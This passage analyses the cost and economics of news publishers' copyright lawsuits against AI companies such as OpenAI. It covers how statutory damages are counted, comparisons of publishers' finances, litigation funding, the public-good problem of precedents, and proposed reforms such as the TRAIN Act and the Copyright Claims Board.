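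Courts disagree about how to apply the rule that a compilation counts as one work. In the leading New York case, *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the appeals court allowed one award for each of two albums, although some of the songs had their own copyrights. It declined to consider whether each song had independent economic value, which is the test several other appeals courts use. The Copyright Alliance relied on that test when it said publishers could claim for individual articles, but a publisher suing in New York probably can't.

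In New York, the number of awards depends on whether the owner issued the works separately or as a unit. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the same court allowed an award for each song that the record companies had also sold on its own. This should help news sites, because they usually publish each article at its own web address. It might also help sites that register a month of articles together, since the court based its decision in *Bryant* on how the owner issued the songs.

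The Times has a harder case for its old articles. More than 95% of those in the suit appeared before OpenAI existed, and readers could get a 1941 sports report only by buying that day's paper. The Times can reply that it had made its archive available online as individual articles before OpenAI copied it. It could also cite *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), a case it lost. The Times argued that a database of old articles was just a revised edition of the newspaper, so it owed its freelancers nothing extra. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because database users saw each article on its own. *Tasini* concerned a different section of the statute, but the same reasoning would now help the Times.

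If the Times loses this point, it can claim for about 35,000 issues. The minimum award would be $26 million, which is less than it has already spent. The maximum would be just over $1 billion, or $5.3 billion if OpenAI infringed wilfully. The Times has the right to have a jury choose the figure, so it could still win a very large award if it persuaded the jury that it deserved one. If it instead received an award for each article, even the minimum would be in the billions, though a judge might reduce a total that large as unfair to the defendants.

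Weekly newspapers have proportionally as much at stake. One that prints 20 articles a week could claim at least $780,000 for each year of its archive if each article counts as a separate work, or at least $39,000 if only each issue does.

### Which publishers could pay

A publisher may be unable to afford a lawsuit that is worth bringing, because it has to pay for years before it collects anything. The Times is spending about $15 million a year. The table compares that with the finances of other publishers. The last two rows are invented examples.

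| Publisher | Annual revenue | Money in hand | $15 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times | $2.8 billion | $1.1 billion in cash and securities, no debt | 0.5% |
| USA TODAY Co. | About $2.1 billion | $86.7 million in cash, $883.8 million of net debt | 0.7% |
| Local paper with 50 employees | $5 million | A few months' costs | 300% |
| Nonprofit newsroom with 10 employees | $1 million | A few months' costs | 1,500% |

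USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, owns USA Today and a large chain of local papers. Judged by revenue, it could afford the suit almost as easily as the Times, but it has very little money to spare. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $4.6 million and announced plans to cut annual costs by $100 million, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* (2026). The Times spent $3.8 million on litigation that quarter, which would have nearly doubled USA TODAY Co.'s loss. A year of such costs would use up 17% of the cash the company had in mid-2026.

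Wealth also affects which bets a publisher can accept. When Axios asked Kopit Levien what the Times would do if it lost, she said the company had worked "to build resilience" to changes in technology. It could lose all $36 million with little effect on its finances. A nonprofit newsroom offered a 50% chance of winning $50 million for a $20 million stake should usually refuse. The bet is worth $5 million on average, but losing would close the newsroom. The inequality is therefore a good guide for the Times but a poor one for anyone who couldn't survive a loss.

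Small publishers may also find it harder to produce evidence. OpenAI says its economist couldn't extend his study of individual users' web visits to The Intercept or the Center for Investigative Reporting because there wasn't enough data, so he looked at their overall traffic instead. A small newsroom that had lost readers to ChatGPT would have the same trouble proving it, however much it spent on experts.

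### How USA TODAY Co. pays for its suit against Google

USA TODAY Co. has been suing Google, a much richer company, since June 2023, accusing it of illegally monopolising the technology for selling online advertising. In *Commitments, contingencies and other matters*, a note in its annual report for 2025, USA TODAY Co. says it does not expect the suit to be "a significant cost to us". It pays for some of the experts and expects that cost to be immaterial.

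Someone other than the company is evidently paying for most of the legal work. 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) lists "Google litigation reimbursements" in the company's income for the third quarter of 2026 but does not identify the payer. The most likely explanations are that the lawyers are working on contingency and refunding some expenses, or that an outside funder is covering those expenses. Google is a less likely source because the case has not gone to trial, and courts usually don't order a losing defendant to pay legal fees until the case ends.

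USA TODAY Co.'s antitrust suit is attractive to anyone offering to pay for it. The company puts its losses through 2024 at $901 million, and antitrust law triples proven damages. If it proved the full amount, the award would be $2.7 billion, and a one-third fee would be about $900 million, roughly the company's market value. The trial is due to start on 5 April 2027.

Antitrust law also makes a losing defendant pay a winning plaintiff's reasonable legal fees, whereas copyright law leaves that to the judge. The US government had already proved much of the case against Google. In October 2025, Judge Kevin Castel barred Google from rearguing points that the Justice Department had proved against it in Virginia, according to PPC Land's *Gannett reports third quarter results announces Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025). In the AI copyright cases, the government sides with the AI companies.

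A publisher deep in debt can pursue an expensive case if the law makes the claim large enough and its lawyers can reuse another plaintiff's evidence. USA TODAY Co. sued OpenAI in October 2026, presumably hoping to use the Times's evidence in the same way.

### Why outside funders may stay away

Litigation funders have had little visible involvement in AI copyright suits, and may have none. Plaintiffs in the Manhattan court generally don't have to reveal who is paying for their suits. The California court that heard the authors' case against Anthropic requires this disclosure in class actions, but in that case the two law firms advanced the money themselves.

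Litigation funders commonly look for likely damages of about ten times a suit's budget. A $20 million suit would then need a $200 million claim, or about 267,000 registered works at the statutory minimum of $750 each. The Times would easily qualify for funding but doesn't need the money, while almost no local paper would qualify by itself.

AI suits are also awkward for funders, who normally spread their money over unrelated cases, expecting some to fail. One appeals court ruling on fair use could defeat every AI training suit in New York. A law firm faces the same risk, but it can reuse research and evidence from one AI suit to the next, which makes each new case cheaper.

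Funding could also change how a case ends. A funder wants its money back with a profit, preferably soon, and has no use for a precedent. It might press a publisher to accept a secret settlement even if the publisher had hoped to establish a right to payment.

### Does everyone benefit when one publisher sues?

Sulzberger's complaint about resources can be put in economic terms. A favourable ruling is close to a public good, because any number of publishers can use it without using it up, and the publisher that paid for the lawsuit can't charge them. Each publisher therefore has a reason to let another one sue, and the industry ends up with fewer lawsuits than would be good for it.

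The argument depends on other publishers being able to use the ruling for free, and to some extent they can. USA TODAY Co. is using the Justice Department's findings against Google in much the same way. Evidence from a case can also help other publishers. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, reported that unsealed material from the OpenAI case could prompt more lawsuits and strengthen publishers' position in licensing talks.

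But publishers that never registered their work, or missed the three-year deadline, would gain little bargaining power from a Times victory because they would have no usable claim of their own. Other publishers could not automatically hold OpenAI to everything the Times had proved. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a new plaintiff to rely on an earlier case's findings against a defendant, but said judges should generally refuse to allow this if the plaintiff could easily have joined that case and chose to wait. The local papers could say that they did sue, and that the judge himself suggested waiting. They would still have to prove that they owned their articles and perhaps that ChatGPT had harmed their own market.

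A worse problem is that a defeat for the Times would also hurt other publishers. It would not formally bind them, but if the appeals court upheld it, every federal trial court in New York, Connecticut and Vermont would have to follow the legal ruling. A Supreme Court decision would apply across the country. Axios wrote that a win for OpenAI and Microsoft would be a "massive blow" to the publishing industry.

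The Times is also an unusual publisher to test the law with. It has the best lawyers and the most articles, but its growth makes harm harder to prove. A regional paper with collapsing traffic might make a more convincing case that it was harmed. That paper could later argue that its case was different, but by then the appeals court would have written its opinion about a company that was doing very well.

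OpenAI alone had faced 14 copyright cases by the end of 2025, according to eWeek's *Pulitzer Winner Sues 6 AI Giants for Billions Over Copyright*, which seems to weaken the idea that too few publishers sue. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that if one member of a group is large enough to gain more from a public good than it costs, that member will pay for it alone and the others will get it free. The Times had at least $4.5 billion at stake if every article counts, so it didn't need other publishers to contribute.

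Cases that someone takes all the way to an appeal may be scarce. Suppose that OpenAI offers the Times $1 billion, that continuing the suit is worth $900 million to the Times on average, and that continuing it would be worth another $500 million to everybody else. The Times should take the money, and its shareholders could fairly complain if it didn't. Other publishers would then lose a precedent they would have paid for if they could. The authors' settlement with Anthropic had much the same effect.

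Branko Brkic, a former editor of South Africa's Daily Maverick, warned in The Nerve that another 30 months could pass without a precedent for the rest of the news media, and that a court decision is worth nothing to a publisher that has already closed. A newspaper that needs money this year may therefore be right to accept a licence on poor terms rather than wait until 2029 for a favourable ruling.

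### Why companies that are sued often tend to win

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished people who go to court once from "repeat players", who face many similar cases. A driver suing an insurer over a crash is in court for the first time. The insurer handles thousands of such claims, so it has specialist lawyers, knows which arguments work and can treat any one loss as a normal cost.

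Galanter also thought a repeat player could "play for rules" by settling the cases it might lose, fighting the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent, and lobbying for changes in the law. Over time the rules move in its favour, even if every judge is fair. He called his article speculative, but later studies found that richer and more experienced parties tend to win more often in the federal appeals courts. The evidence from the Supreme Court is more mixed.

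OpenAI fits the description of a repeat player well. It can use the same fair use argument and many of the same experts against newspapers, novelists and anyone else who sues. It also has powerful supporters. The 20 briefs it quoted in October included one from Khosla Ventures, as Rijo noted, a venture capital firm that was an early investor in OpenAI. (Others came from groups with no obvious financial interest, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation.)

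The defendants are also much richer. Microsoft had revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, or $32 million an hour, so the Times's entire AI legal bill equals a little over an hour of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI depends more on its investors. In October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside some of their investors' money to settle copyright suits, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Consider Using Investor Funds to Cover AI Copyright Suits* (2025). A legal bill doesn't put pressure on a company in that position, though an $8 billion claim can.

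OpenAI would have a reason to spend more than the Times even if both had the same amount of money. A ruling that training is fair use would protect OpenAI against every publisher and author at once, and OpenAI would keep most of that benefit, although Meta and Google would also gain without paying for the case. If the Times won, it would get only a share of the benefit, because other publishers could use the precedent too.

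Galanter's account doesn't explain everything. Anthropic was a rich repeat player, yet it paid $1.5 billion to authors who mostly had never sued anyone. They managed this because their lawyers were repeat players too. One of their firms, Susman Godfrey, also represents the Times, and Loevy & Loevy plays the same role for several small newsrooms. Galanter recognised that specialist lawyers could help, but warned that a lawyer with many clients may put results across all their cases ahead of one client's interests. He expected more from organising people with similar claims to act as one repeat player, which is roughly what Denmark's publishers have done.

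### The case for keeping lawsuits expensive

Some people defend high legal costs because a publisher that has to risk its own money will think harder about whether it has a case. If suing were cheap, AI companies might face thousands of flimsy claims from copyright owners hoping for a quick settlement, and statutory damages would make even those claims frightening.

High legal costs keep out small claims, whether strong or weak. Getty could afford to argue a training claim in London without proof that the training had happened in Britain, while a local paper with registered articles and clear evidence of copying could not afford to sue. Early dismissal is a better way to remove weak claims, and the defendants in New York have used it several times.

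A more serious objection is that a publisher victory might favor the richest AI companies over smaller ones. The United States (2026) told Stein that a ruling for the Times would "severely hamper" scientific progress and leave only the richest companies able to pay for training material. A fee of $50 million a year, the most Meta will pay News Corp, is trivial for Microsoft, but Ross Intelligence raised only about $13 million in its main funding rounds.

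The size of this effect depends on how publishers charge. If each one demands a large fixed fee, a start-up won't be able to buy what it needs. If they sell collective licences priced by use, a company with few customers will pay little. The start-up would also owe nothing for the copying that OpenAI did years ago. But OpenAI already has its trained models and the revenue from them, so it could probably pay for its past copying and still be ahead. The objection is a good reason to care about how licences are structured, but a weak reason to let everyone copy for free, since the cost of computing already keeps most start-ups from training the largest models.

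### Ways to make enforcement cheaper

Congress could copy antitrust law and require an AI company that loses to pay the publisher's legal fees, without requiring a losing publisher to pay the company's. This would help with strong claims, but less than it seems, because federal courts applying such laws usually award fees for the lawyers' hours and add nothing for the risk of losing. A firm that spends $20 million of its time on the small-town paper's case and has an even chance of winning would get back $10 million on average, plus its share of a tiny award, so it would still turn the case down.

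The United States also has a cheap tribunal for copyright disputes, the Copyright Claims Board, which opened in 2022. Filing a claim costs $100, and nobody needs a lawyer. The board can award statutory damages to owners who registered late, which a federal court can't. But it can award no more than $30,000 in a case, less than a tenth of the small-town paper's minimum claim in federal court, and its decisions don't set precedent. More importantly, anyone named in a claim can opt out, and the owner must then sue in federal court or drop the claim. OpenAI would have strong reasons to opt out. Congress couldn't easily make the board compulsory, because the Constitution gives defendants a right to a jury in cases like these.

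Making AI companies disclose their training data would reduce a larger part of the cost. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let a copyright owner who suspected copying get a subpoena from a court clerk for the training records. If the company refused to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. A local paper could then find out what OpenAI had copied before deciding whether to sue, instead of hiring a consultant to search datasets that only resemble OpenAI's.

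The wording of a disclosure rule matters to small publishers. The European Union already requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, but under its template large developers need to list only the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text taken. That list will probably include a national newspaper but may leave out a village news site. In the United States, disclosure would also start a paper's three years to sue, because a paper that could look up the copying would struggle to say it hadn't known.

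None of these changes would remove the registration problem, which Nieman Lab found in 2024 affected most digital news publishers. Congress could let news publishers register late and still claim statutory damages for AI training, perhaps at a lower rate. At $100 an article, the small-town paper would have a claim for $50,000, which is too little to sue over alone, but 4,000 such papers would together have a claim for $200 million, enough for a law firm to take seriously. However, a new right to damages would probably apply only to future copying, and the AI companies have already copied the archives.
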